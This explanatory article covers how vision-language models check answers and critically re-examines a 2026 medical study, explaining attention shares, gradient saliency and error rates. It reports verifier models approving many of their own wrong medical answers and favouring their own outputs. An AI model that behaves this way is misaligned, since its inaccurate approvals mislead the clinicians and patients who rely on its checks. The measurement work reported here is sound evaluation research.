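# Lazy verification in vision-language models and what saliency maps show about it

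## How a vision-language model answers a question and checks an answer

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image and text and writes text in reply. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, charts and medical scans, and to check answers, often ones the same model has just produced. Does a model use the image when it checks an answer, and how could anyone tell?

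A model can "look" at an image in two senses. The first is that the numbers derived from the image carry a large weight somewhere in the computation. The second is that the verdict depends on the image, so a different image would have led to a different verdict. Either can be true without the other.

### From picture to tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. An image must also be converted into a sequence of vectors before the model can use it.

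Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, did this in about the simplest way possible. Their model, LLaVA, joins two networks that already existed: a vision encoder called CLIP and a language model called Vicuna. The encoder cuts the image into a grid of square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which they exchange information. A single matrix then converts each of these vectors into one of the same length as the language model's word vectors:

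$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ is the encoder's output, $W$ is the matrix, and $H_v$ contains the image tokens. The input contains both image and text tokens, and the language model processes both in the same way. Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained $W$ and the language model together, leaving the encoder unchanged in both stages.

The successor model, LLaVA-1.5, takes images at 336 by 336 pixels and replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes. Its patches are 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 image tokens. A short question takes perhaps twenty text tokens, so the image usually fills most of the input. Each image token represents its patch only loosely, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches. A token from one corner may carry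 information about the centre.

Newer models are somewhat more complicated. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that merge each two-by-two block of visual features into one image token and vary the number of tokens with the size of the image. These models also use DeepStack, which feeds features from several layers of the encoder into several layers of the language model. According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), the original DeepStack adds close-up crops, which for a square photograph have four times as many tokens as the main view, while Qwen's version keeps the main view's grid and token count. In both versions, some visual information enters the language model at later layers instead of through its input.

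### Attention and the image attention share

Inside the language model, the text positions obtain information about the image through attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the architecture that these models use, the transformer. In each attention layer, every position $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The layer compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position it may draw on, and converts the resulting scores into weights:

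$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

This is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights at position $i$ add up to one. Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The layer's output at position $i$ is then the weighted average of the values, $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$.

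The sums stop at $i$ because a position in this kind of model can draw only on itself and on what came before it. When the image precedes the question, the question's tokens can take in the image, but the image tokens cannot take in the question. (Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA on both orders, chosen at random.)

For example, suppose an input has three image positions with scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, and two text positions with scores of 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1, 1, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 13.11. The first image position therefore gets a weight of 7.39 / 13.11, or about 0.56, and the three image positions together get 9.39 / 13.11, or about 0.72.

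That last figure is the image attention share. If $V$ is the set of positions that hold image tokens, then at output position $i$, in layer $\ell$ and head $h$, the share is

$$S_i^{(\ell,h)} = \sum_{j \in V} \alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

The superscripts are there because a model has many sets of attention weights. Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The text-writing half of the 2017 transformer had six layers with eight heads each, so its self-attention produced 48 sets of weights at every position. Current models have far more. A single reported value for attention to the image therefore comes from one chosen layer and head, or from an average over many of them.

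The share also depends on the output position at which it is measured. A ten-token answer has ten such positions. The model predicts each word at the position just before it, so that is where to read the weights that went into the word. The share at the first word of an answer may differ from the share at the word that determines whether the answer is right, and an average over the whole output mixes both with the shares at punctuation.

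The definition also assumes that attention weight is divided between image tokens and text tokens, as it is in LLaVA. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview, describes another common design, cross-attention, in which extra layers let the text draw on the image separately. Softmax weights in these layers cover only image tokens, so the image's share is always one and gives no information about what the model is doing.

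### What a gradient is

Researchers read both attention weights and gradients as signs of what a model uses. Before a model picks its next token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. If raising the brightness of one pixel by 0.001 raises the score for the word "right" in an answer by 0.002, the score's slope with respect to that pixel is about 2. The gradient is the list of such slopes, one for each number in the input.

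An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes for all the pixels in one backward pass, so the model doesn't have to run once per pixel. The model is a long chain of simple operations, and the slope of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its operations. For example, if a small change in a patch changes an image token twice as much, and a change in that token changes the score three times as much, the slope from patch to score is 6. Where several routes lead from the patch to the score, their contributions add up. Backpropagation applies these rules starting at the chosen score and working backwards through the language model's layers to the image tokens, then through the projection and the encoder to the pixels.

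A patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours has 588 slopes. To draw a gradient heatmap, researchers reduce these to a single number, such as the length of the vector they form, and colour each patch by its number. Some researchers compute slopes only back to the image tokens, which takes less computation but leaves out the mixing between patches inside the encoder.

A gradient is always computed for a particular output score, so a map for the word "right" measures something different from a map for the word "correct", even on the same image. A gradient also describes the effect of a very small change, which can be quite different from the effect of a large change such as blacking out a patch.

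### One model, two roles

Suppose the image is a chest X-ray taken from the front, showing fluid around the patient's left lung, called a pleural effusion. The model is asked which side the effusion is on. By convention, such an X-ray shows the patient as if facing the viewer, so the patient's left is on the right of the picture. The model wrongly answers "right".

The model that produced that answer is the generator. A verifier is a model that receives the image, the question and the answer, now called the candidate, and judges whether it is correct. In self-verification, the same model judges its own answer in a fresh context, without the earlier exchange. In the X-ray example, the verifier might return the verdict "correct", a confidence of 0.9 and a line about fluid visible on the right.

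Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, studied this set-up on medical images and published their prompts. Both calls include the image and the question. The generator's prompt describes the model as a medical imaging expert and includes instructions to "look at the image carefully" and answer concisely. The verifier's prompt describes the model as a "verification expert" and includes the proposed answer. It does not include an instruction to look at the image, only to reply with a verdict of correct or incorrect, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a brief explanation.

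The two calls therefore differ in several ways. The verifier receives more text, including a ready-made answer, and its first substantive output is a judgement rather than a finding. The format also puts the verdict before the explanation. Because each token can depend only on earlier ones, the explanation cannot influence the verdict when the model follows this format.

*Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets up the verifier differently. A model produces several answers to each question, then sees all of its own answers together and is asked which one is best. It can pick the best answer even when all of them are wrong, so errors are easier to count when the verifier judges one answer at a time.

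### Counting the errors

Scoring a verifier requires knowing which candidate answers are correct. Medical datasets include reference answers, which the verifier never receives. A correct candidate may be worded differently from the reference, such as "on the left side" instead of "left", so Jin and colleagues used a text-only language model to judge whether the two meant the same thing. A human expert agreed with its judgments on 98 of 100 sampled answers, so mislabelled candidates are probably not a large source of error in their counts.

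With the labels in hand, every verdict falls into one of four boxes. Here are invented counts for a verifier that judges 100 candidates:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Incorrect candidates | 28 | 12 | 40 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect candidates that the verifier calls correct, which here is 28 / 40, or 70%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that it does not accept, here 6 / 60, or 10%. Papers usually call these the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). These names are confusing in a medical paper because "positive" refers to the verifier accepting a candidate, not to the patient having a disease.

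Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 66 / 100 in this example. That sounds passable until one considers a verifier that accepts everything. It would get 60 out of 100 without doing any work, and if the generator had been right 90 times in 100, it would get 90. Balanced accuracy removes this dependence on the generator. It is the mean of the share of correct candidates accepted and the share of incorrect candidates rejected:

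$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{false acceptance rate} + \text{false rejection rate}}{2}$$

The verifier in the table has a balanced accuracy of (90% + 30%) / 2 = 60%. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%, because it accepts 100% of the correct candidates and rejects 0% of the incorrect ones. One that rejects everything also scores 50%. More generally, a verifier that accepts a share $p$ of candidates regardless of whether they are correct has a balanced accuracy of $(p + 1 - p)/2$, which is 50% for every $p$. Balanced accuracy therefore shows when a verifier has lowered its false acceptance rate just by accepting fewer candidates, without getting better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

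Balanced accuracy weights the two errors equally, though in practice one is often worse than the other. Jin and colleagues regard false acceptance as the more dangerous error in medicine because it approves a wrong finding. If the verdict is then fed back to the model, the wrong finding may persist through every later round of correction.

### Why checking was expected to be easier

Self-verification is attractive because, for many problems, checking an answer is shorter than finding it and uses different steps. Solving $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6 = 0$ takes some algebra, but checking whether 3 is a solution takes one line: 27 − 54 + 33 − 6 = 0. An error in the algebra is also unlikely to recur in the check, since the two calculations share few steps.

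Wu and colleagues cite work by Song and others which found that language models are often better at verifying answers than at generating them. If so, a model can write several answers, pick the best, and get better results without outside help. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether this is also true of vision-language models.

Jin and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it does so automatically. A candidate answer gives the verifier a claim to test, but not the visual evidence needed to test it. To judge whether the effusion is on the right, the verifier has to find the fluid and work out which side of the patient it is on, just as the generator did. The verifier has no equivalent of substituting 3 into the equation unless someone devises one.

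In a model like LLaVA, the encoder processes the image without access to the prompt, so the same image produces the same image tokens in the call that answers the question and the call that checks the answer. If the tokens omit a faint line at the edge of a collapsed lung in the first call, they omit it in the second too. Only the language model's processing of those tokens can change between the two calls.

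The argument has limits, because a candidate answer can narrow the problem. "What is abnormal in this image?" has many possible answers, while "Is there an effusion?" has two, and one can often recognise a finding one would not have come up with. How much this helps should depend on the original question. If that question already offers only left or right, the candidate narrows nothing. Seeing a candidate may also do harm. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that saw a proposed answer tended to agree with it.

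The verifier that accepted "right" may have based its verdict on the question and the candidate answer, making little use of the X-ray. Jin and colleagues test a similar explanation from earlier research, that models can make judgements with too little grounding in the image. Or the verifier may have seen the fluid on the right of the picture and, like the generator, confused the picture's right with the patient's. Both cases add one to the same box in the table. Making the model rely more on the image could help in the first case, but in the second the model could simply misread the X-ray again.

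## The 2026 medical study that named the lazy verifier

Jin and colleagues released the first version of *Verification Mirage* in May 2026 and later revised it. The phrase "lazy verifier" comes from the first version. They found that models attend less to an image when checking an answer than when answering the question, and suggested that this is why models approve so many wrong answers. The later version has stronger tests of some of the same claims, so it matters which version a number comes from.

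### Models, questions and labels

Both versions cover six open-weight models, five medical datasets and seven types of question. The models had to be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, because researchers can't read attention weights or gradients from a model that a company offers only through a web interface.

In the later version, three of the six models are general-purpose (Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Phi-4-multimodal) and three are medical (MedGemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision). They are small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters where the name gives a size, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

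The datasets VQA-RAD and SLAKE contain questions about radiology images, and PathVQA covers pathology. PMC-VQA and MedXpert-QA cover a wider mix of medical images, and MedXpert-QA is meant to test expert-level reasoning. The seven types of question require a model to recognise the imaging method, identify anatomy, classify a disease, judge spatial relations (such as whether an effusion is on the left or the right), measure or count, reason about causes, or choose between possible diagnoses.

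The wrong candidates are the model's own mistakes, not errors that the researchers planted. This makes the test harder, because the model had rated those answers as likely.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the answers in the first version, as the judge model. For the later version, Jin and colleagues rejudged 1,503 answers labelled "incorrect" and changed only five to "correct".

### How often the verifiers accept wrong answers

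The table gives results from the later version, averaged over the five datasets. Jin and colleagues report the false acceptance rates and balanced accuracies, and the false rejection rates follow from the definition of balanced accuracy.

| Model | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate (calculated) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | 46.4% | 36.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5% | 29.7% | 56.9% |
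| Lingshu-7B | 66.8% | 19.8% | 56.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4% | 16.9% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9% | 6.7% | 53.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9% | 2.8% | 52.7% |

The average false acceptance rate is 71.0%. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepts 92% of its own wrong answers and about 97% of its right ones, so its verdicts are almost useless for telling them apart. Phi-4-multimodal accepts fewer than half of its wrong answers, but it also rejects more than a third of its right ones. No model reaches a balanced accuracy of 60%, where chance is 50%.

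False acceptance varies much more between models (46% to 92%) than between datasets (68% on SLAKE to 76% on MedXpert-QA). It does seem to depend on whether the images are medical. In a test of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on a sample of medical questions than on a sample of general ones. The researchers treat this as a reason to study medical images and don't claim that something about medicine causes the gap.

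An acceptance can mean little even from Phi-4-multimodal, the strictest model in the table. In another test, the researchers took 255 cases in which it had accepted an answer and had it judge a competing answer to the same question about the same image. It accepted both in 187 cases. In 68 of the 255 cases, the two answers were a plain yes and a plain no. It accepted both in 63 of these, so it wasn't testing either answer in those cases. The sample includes only cases in which the model had already accepted one answer, so the rate over all answers would be lower.

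### The grounding comparison

In the first version of the paper, Jin and colleagues investigated why the verifiers accept so much by comparing the two roles on paired examples. In each pair, a model handled the same example once as generator and once as verifier. They pooled the pairs from five models and computed two quantities for each role, the image saliency fraction and the mean gradient activation. Judging by its name, the image saliency fraction is the share of total saliency that falls on the image, which would make it related to the image attention share. The mean gradient activation appears to be an average strength of the gradient heatmap.

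Generators scored higher than verifiers on both measures. Their image saliency fraction was 2.7 percentage points higher (Cohen's $d$ = 2.33), and their mean gradient activation was 0.020 higher ($d$ = 0.60). Both differences had p-values below 0.001, so differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if the two roles were the same. The direction was the same in all seven types of question.

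A $d$ of 2.33 looks enormous. Cohen's $d$ is a difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these thresholds are arbitrary and that researchers use the name $d$ for several different calculations. One of them divides by the spread of the values themselves. Another, for paired measurements, divides by the spread of the differences within pairs:

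$$d_z = \frac{M_{\text{diff}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}, \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SD_1^2 + SD_2^2 - 2\,r\,SD_1\,SD_2}$$

Here $M_{\text{diff}}$ is the average difference, $SD_1$ and $SD_2$ are the standard deviations in the two roles, and $r$ is the correlation between the roles. If examples with a high value for the generator also have a high value for the verifier, $r$ is close to 1 and $S_{\text{diff}}$ is small, so a tiny average difference can produce a very large $d$.

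Suppose the image saliency fraction has a standard deviation of 0.05 in both roles and $r$ is 0.973. Then $S_{\text{diff}}$ is $0.05 \times \sqrt{2 \times 0.027}$, or about 0.0116, and a gap of 0.027 gives a $d$ of 2.3. If we divide the same gap by 0.05 instead, $d$ is only 0.54.

If the published $d$ of 2.33 was calculated from paired differences, the gap was very consistent. Assuming those differences are normally distributed, the generator would have the higher fraction in about 99% of pairs. A $d$ of 0.60 corresponds to about 73% of pairs, so one of the five models could show the opposite gap in every pair when measured with gradients. Neither value shows whether a shift of 2.7 percentage points is enough to change a verdict.

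We'd expect a consistent gap if models systematically used the image less when checking, but also if the two prompts differed in some fixed way, such as length, that moved the fraction by a similar amount every time.

Jin and colleagues also showed two examples in which the verifier's heatmap is almost dark and the saliency on its image tokens is close to zero. These examples don't fit well with the averages. If the verifier's fraction is near zero and the gap is the usual 0.027, then the generator's fraction is only about 3%, which doesn't suggest close inspection either. If the generator's fraction is 10%, then the gap is about six standard deviations above the average gap (again taking $d$ to be the paired kind), so the example is far from typical. A dark heatmap can also come from the choice of colour scale, or from a verdict so certain that small changes to the image barely change its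 score.

The researchers inferred from the averages and examples that the verifier judges whether an answer is plausible as text and relies too little on the image. They cautioned that the analysis is correlational. Low saliency and poor verification occurred together, but the researchers did not change one to see what happened to the other.

### Gaps in the evidence for laziness

The first version also has no formula for either quantity, and Jin and colleagues didn't name the layers and heads they used or the output score whose gradient they computed. These choices could change the result, since attention shares depend on the output position and gradients depend on the output score. Without the definitions, other researchers can't repeat the measurement or tell whether the figures for the two roles are comparable.

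The researchers wrote in their introduction that the gap is especially large on false acceptances. That would be important evidence, but they reported no breakdown by verdict to support it. The natural test would use only the wrong candidates and compare the verifier's image saliency fraction on those it accepted with its fraction on those it rejected. If low attention to the image leads to false acceptance, the fraction should be lower on the accepted ones.

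An average over all verdicts can't replace this test. A candidate answer can narrow the question, so a verifier might reach the right verdict using less information from the image than a generator needs.

The results by question type also fit the explanation poorly. If low attention caused the verifiers' unreliable approval, which the researchers call the "mirage", we would expect verification to be worst where the gap between the roles was widest. The gap was widest on spatial and quantitative questions, but quantitative questions were the most resistant to the mirage. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since there are just seven question types and their false acceptance rates overlapped heavily in the later version.

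### What the 57-fold odds ratio measures

In the first version, Jin and colleagues also report that the odds of a verifier error are 57 times higher when the generator has made an error. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4.) The two roles therefore seem to fail together, possibly because the model misses the same things in the image when checking as it did when answering.

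The number can't show this, because of how the errors are defined. If the generator was wrong, the candidate is incorrect, and the only error the verifier can make is to accept it. If the generator was right, the only error the verifier can make is to reject the candidate. So the ratio is simply

$$\frac{\text{odds(verifier error} \mid \text{generator wrong)}}{\text{odds(verifier error} \mid \text{generator right)}} = \frac{\text{odds(false acceptance)}}{\text{odds(false rejection)}}$$

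The odds ratio of 57.4 is large, as it would be for any verifier that accepts nearly everything. It is $e^{4.050}$, where 4.050 is the slope of a logistic regression, a standard method for relating odds to other variables. With the intercept of −2.125, that slope gives a false rejection rate of 10.7% and a false acceptance rate of 87.3%, for a balanced accuracy of 51%.

A program that ignores the image, the question and the answer, and accepts 88.3% of candidates at random, has a false acceptance rate of 88.3% and a false rejection rate of 11.7%. Its odds ratio is $(0.883/0.117)^2$, which is also about 57. The program shares no blind spots with the generator, because it doesn't process the image.

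The averages in the table show the same thing for real models. The odds of false acceptance are roughly 400 times the odds of false rejection for HuatuoGPT-Vision and only about 1.5 times for Phi-4-multimodal, yet the two models' balanced accuracies are only six points apart. The ratio measures leniency, or how far a verifier's errors lean towards acceptance. A verifier could repeat many of the generator's misreadings and still have a ratio near 1 if it also rejected enough correct answers.

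The corresponding ratio in the later version is 56.2. Jin and colleagues state the equivalence themselves there and use the ratio to describe the direction of the errors.

### A better test of whether models miss their own errors

In the later version, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, to separate any particular trouble a model has with its own mistakes from general leniency. The models had given 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions, so the test produced 122,364 judgments. Every verifier used the same prompt and wasn't told which model had written the answer. Since all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a false acceptance.

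Some verifiers accept more than others, and some models' errors are more convincing than others'. The researchers allowed for both with a regression that can be written as

$$\log \frac{P(\text{accept})}{1 - P(\text{accept})} = a_v + b_g + c_d + s_v \cdot \text{self} + u$$

Here $a_v$ is the general leniency of verifier $v$, $b_g$ is how readily verifiers accept the errors of generator $g$, and $c_d$ is an adjustment for the dataset. The term $u$ combines adjustments for individual questions and inputs and for combinations of question and verifier. The variable "self" is 1 when the verifier wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so the odds of acceptance are multiplied by $e^{s_v}$ when the error is the verifier's own.

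This factor was above 1 for all six models, with p-values below 0.001 after correction for six tests. It was 2.32 for Lingshu, 2.37 for Phi-4-multimodal, 3.17 for Qwen3-VL, 4.36 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, 5.38 for Gemma 4 and 8.53 for MedGemma. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' errors, a factor of 2.32 means it accepts about 78% of comparable errors of its own, and 8.53 means about 93%. These factors are much better evidence than the 57-fold ratio that generator and verifier errors are linked.

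A model might, however, favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong, perhaps because of their style. Jin and colleagues tested this on 1,200 answers, half of them correct, again with all six models as verifiers. On average, a model accepted its own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the difference was 10.5 points, so a good part of the effect is a general preference for the model's own answers. The remaining 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0) are specific to errors.

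Even this remainder depends heavily on one model. The difference between wrong and right answers was 26 points for Gemma 4 but averaged only 3.3 points over the other five models. MedGemma, which had the largest odds ratio in the first test, favoured its own right answers slightly more than its wrong ones.

There is also a ceiling problem, because a verifier that accepts nearly all correct answers has little room to favour its own. Its preference will therefore look smaller on correct answers when measured in percentage points. HuatuoGPT-Vision's preference for its own answers is 10 points larger when they are wrong, but this difference disappears when measured in odds (a ratio of 0.99). None of the six models shows a statistically significant difference in odds after correction for multiple tests. It is fairly clear that these models favour their own wrong answers, but much less clear that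 they do so because the answers are wrong.

A lazy verifier would produce this pattern, because a verifier that judged only textual plausibility would tend to approve the answer that the same model had just found most plausible. A verifier that used the image but repeated the generator's misreading would also produce it. Jin and colleagues leave the mechanism open and mention shared blind spots and answer style as possibilities. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the image, as the researchers did in later tests.

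### Asking a different model to check

The odds ratios suggest that having a different model check the answers should help, because a verifier is less likely to accept another model's errors than comparable errors of its own. But the choice of verifier also matters. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepts 92% of its own errors. Dividing the odds by its odds ratio of 4.36 suggests that it would accept roughly 72% of comparable errors by other models, whereas Phi-4-multimodal accepts 46% of its own. This rough estimate suggests that a model can sometimes catch more of its own errors than a different verifier would.

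In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in text-only language models. They used 37 models and nine sets of problems, including school mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Their verifiers wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas the medical study's prompt asks for the verdict first.

The study measured a verifier's benefit by its "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. The invented verifier in the first section's example accepted 82 of 100 answers, and 54 of those 82, or 65.9%, were correct. Before checking, 60% were correct, so the gain is 5.9 percentage points. This is the improvement one would get from generating answers until the verifier accepted one, with no limit on the number of tries.

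Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of unrelated models. The gain also fell as the answers of the checking model and the model being checked became more similar. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to accept those from unrelated models.

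Part of this may be because a strong model's remaining mistakes are on hard problems, where any verifier would struggle. The regression in the medical study tries to separate this effect from a preference for familiar answers, but the averages that Lu and colleagues report don't. Another reason self-checking adds little for recent reasoning models, Lu and colleagues suggest, is that these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models' outputs, but in only 1 to 2% of outputs from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

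None of these problems involved an image. Text-only models can also be poor at catching their own mistakes, so when a vision-language model approves its own misreading of an X-ray, that alone is not evidence that it underused the X-ray.

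## Measuring attention to the image when the prompt changes

In Jin and colleagues' study, the verifier's prompt is longer than the generator's. Longer text can lower the share of attention that goes to the image even if the model gives every image token the same score.

A longer prompt can reduce the image's share of attention even if no image token's score changes. Suppose an input has 576 image tokens, as in LLaVA-1.5, and each has an illustrative unnormalised weight (the exponential of its score) of 0.1 at the output position, while each text token has a weight of 1. With 40 text tokens, the image share is 57.6 / (57.6 + 40), or 59%. With 120 text tokens, it is 57.6 / (57.6 + 120), or 32%.

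Even five more text tokens would lower the share in this example from 59.0% to 56.1%, a drop about as large as the gap on which the lazy-verifier claim is based.

Comparing the average weight per token instead of the sum works in the example, where a text token has ten times the weight of an image token at either length, but real models are less consistent. *When Language Overrules* (2025) uses an index that compares attention per text token with attention per non-text token. In the audio model Qwen2-Audio, repeating the audio tokens ten times raised this index from 1.16 to 8.70, though the repetition added no information. The ratio would have stayed the same if the repeated tokens had kept their scores, so the repetition must have changed the scores as well. Sums and averages can also give opposite impressions. In the video model VideoLLaMA3, the index reached 157 in the late layers, yet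 the video tokens together received 50.9% of the attention in the last two layers.

### An experiment with a prompt control

In *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026) measured how attention shifts when only the instructions change. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 500 yes/no questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object appears in a photograph. The model answered each question with no extra prompt, with a verification prompt, and with a "neutral" prompt of added text. The researchers read the attention weights in all 32 layers, averaged over heads, at the last input position, where the model predicts the first word of its answer.

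They computed the image attention share, the share on instruction tokens, and the entropy of the weights:

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

Entropy is low when a few tokens hold most of the weight and high when the weight is spread out. An even split over $n$ tokens gives an entropy of $\log n$.

The image share fell in 29 of the 32 layers under the verification prompt. The table shows seven layers, numbered from 0, and all changes are measured against the results with no extra prompt.

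| Layer | Image share, verification (change in points) | Instruction share, verification | Entropy, verification | Entropy, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17.1 | 60% | −8.8% | −13.3% |
| 11 | −2.5 | 44% | +11.2% | +1.2% |
| 14 | −2.8 | 40% | +2.1% | −16.6% |
| 15 | −2.1 | 39% | −3.2% | −23.0% |
| 16 | −4.0 | 39% | −4.4% | −20.5% |
| 23 | −0.2 | 15% | +6.2% | +0.7% |
| 31 | −0.8 | 28% | +5.6% | +8.4% |

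Dilution alone could produce these falls. If all the instruction tokens are new to the prompt and take attention from every other token in proportion, then when they receive 60% of the attention at layer 1, the image loses 60% of its starting share. That share would fall by 17.1 points if it started at 28.5%, and by the amount reported at layer 14 if it started at 7%. The paper gives the changes but not the starting shares, so its figures can't rule out dilution.

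The neutral prompt is meant to separate the effect of asking for verification from the effect of adding text. At layer 14, entropy with the verification prompt was almost the same as with no extra prompt, but 18.7 points higher than with the neutral prompt. Without the neutral prompt as a control, a researcher would have concluded that asking for verification had almost no effect at that layer. The comparison between generator and verifier needs a similar control, because its two prompts differ in more than the task.

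However, Huang and colleagues don't report the image share for the neutral condition, so we don't know whether the share fell because the prompt asked for verification or because it was longer. The experiment also compares two ways of telling a model to rely on the image, because the neutral prompt opens with the same sentence as the verification prompt and then lists rules, such as describing only what is visible and not inferring objects from prior knowledge. The neutral prompt has about 60 words, against 43 in the verification prompt.

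The entropy figures are also unstable. Verification prompting raised entropy at layer 15 by 27.2% in a pilot with 100 questions but lowered it by 3.2% in the main experiment. That discrepancy is larger than the biggest difference between the verification and neutral prompts (19.8 points). The researchers call the attention analysis observational.

Still, the experiment shows that a fall in image share isn't specific to checking. The model answered the same questions with more instructions, without ever judging a candidate answer, and its image share fell anyway. The verification prompt also left overall accuracy almost unchanged, correcting 88 answers and spoiling 89 on the full set of 2,910 questions from which the 500 came.

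### Attention sinks

A summed share also includes weight on tokens that contribute little to the answer. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines an attention sink as a token that receives a large attention weight but makes a small contribution. The first token of the input is often a sink. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head still assigns weight when no token is relevant. Weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds little to the head's output.

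Image tokens can also be attention sinks. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten models on photographs in which a box marks the object the question is about. They counted an image token outside the box as a sink if it received at least 100 times an even share of the attention to the image. In seven models, a few such tokens received 24% to 81% of all attention to the image at the layer where they were strongest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens per image received 66%.

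The key vectors of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink. To test whether this direction causes the effect, the researchers replaced the keys of eight randomly chosen image tokens with the text sink's key. Those tokens then received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image, compared with at most 9% when given a random key of the same length.

They also moved the keys of the image sinks out of this direction, and the attention went back to the text sink. In four models, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, while accuracy changed by at most three points. Attention to the image can therefore fall by far more than the lazy-verifier gap with little effect on the answers. The image sinks in these models held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output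 at that layer, because their value vectors are small.

In Gemma 4, by contrast, most layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, and the text sink often lies outside it. A few image tokens attract the attention weight instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary size, and editing their keys does change the model's output. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window, a third to a half of the question's attention in these layers moved back to the text. So input length can shift Gemma 4's attention between image and text for a reason unrelated to the task. Jin and colleagues' later version includes both Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, and averaging the image's share of attention across the two would combine measurements that mean different things.

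To see how sinks can distort a comparison, suppose a generator has an image share of 40%, with 26 points on sinks, and a verifier has an image share of 36%, with 20 points on sinks. The verifier's total is lower, but its weight on the rest of the image is higher, at 16 points instead of 14. (These numbers are invented.)

Discarding every token with a high weight would be a mistake, though. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the image tokens that act as sinks in the language model are nearly identical across images (similarity above 0.95), so they can hold little information about any particular image. But according to *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025), sinks that arise earlier, in the vision encoder, carry coarse information about the scene.

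The result also depends on which layers are measured. In the examples in *SAGE* (2026), attention in the early and final layers concentrated on almost the same image regions under three different prompts, while attention in the middle layers changed with the prompt. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) tested models that take video and sound, and found that blocking attention to the video and audio tokens in layers 31 to 35 left accuracy unchanged or slightly higher, even though visual sinks had strong attention weights there. Averaging over all layers gives these layers as much influence as the middle ones.

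### Image information in text tokens

Attention to image tokens can also be low because other tokens already carry their information. When the question's tokens attend to the image in one layer, a weighted average of the image tokens' values becomes part of the question tokens' vectors. In a later layer, the output position can get this information from the question's tokens without attending to the image.

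*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) measured attention in InternVL2-76B, an 80-layer model, using 80 photographs and the prompt "describe the image". The prompt's tokens made up less than 5% of the total but received over 60% of the attention from the generated words.

The researchers then blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens in every layer and compared the objects in the new description with those in the original. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented objects. The highest achievable score was about 0.8, because the language model that compared the descriptions identified objects inconsistently. When the generated words couldn't attend to the image tokens, F1 was 0.4, and the descriptions still named prominent objects. When the prompt's tokens couldn't attend to the image, F1 was 0, and the model gave replies such as an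 apology for being unable to describe images.

The text tokens held only a rough summary, and fine details came directly from the image tokens, mostly in layers 20 to 40. Blocking attention to the image from layer 40 onwards barely changed the descriptions. Low attention to the image in the second half of this network would therefore not show that the model had failed to use the image.

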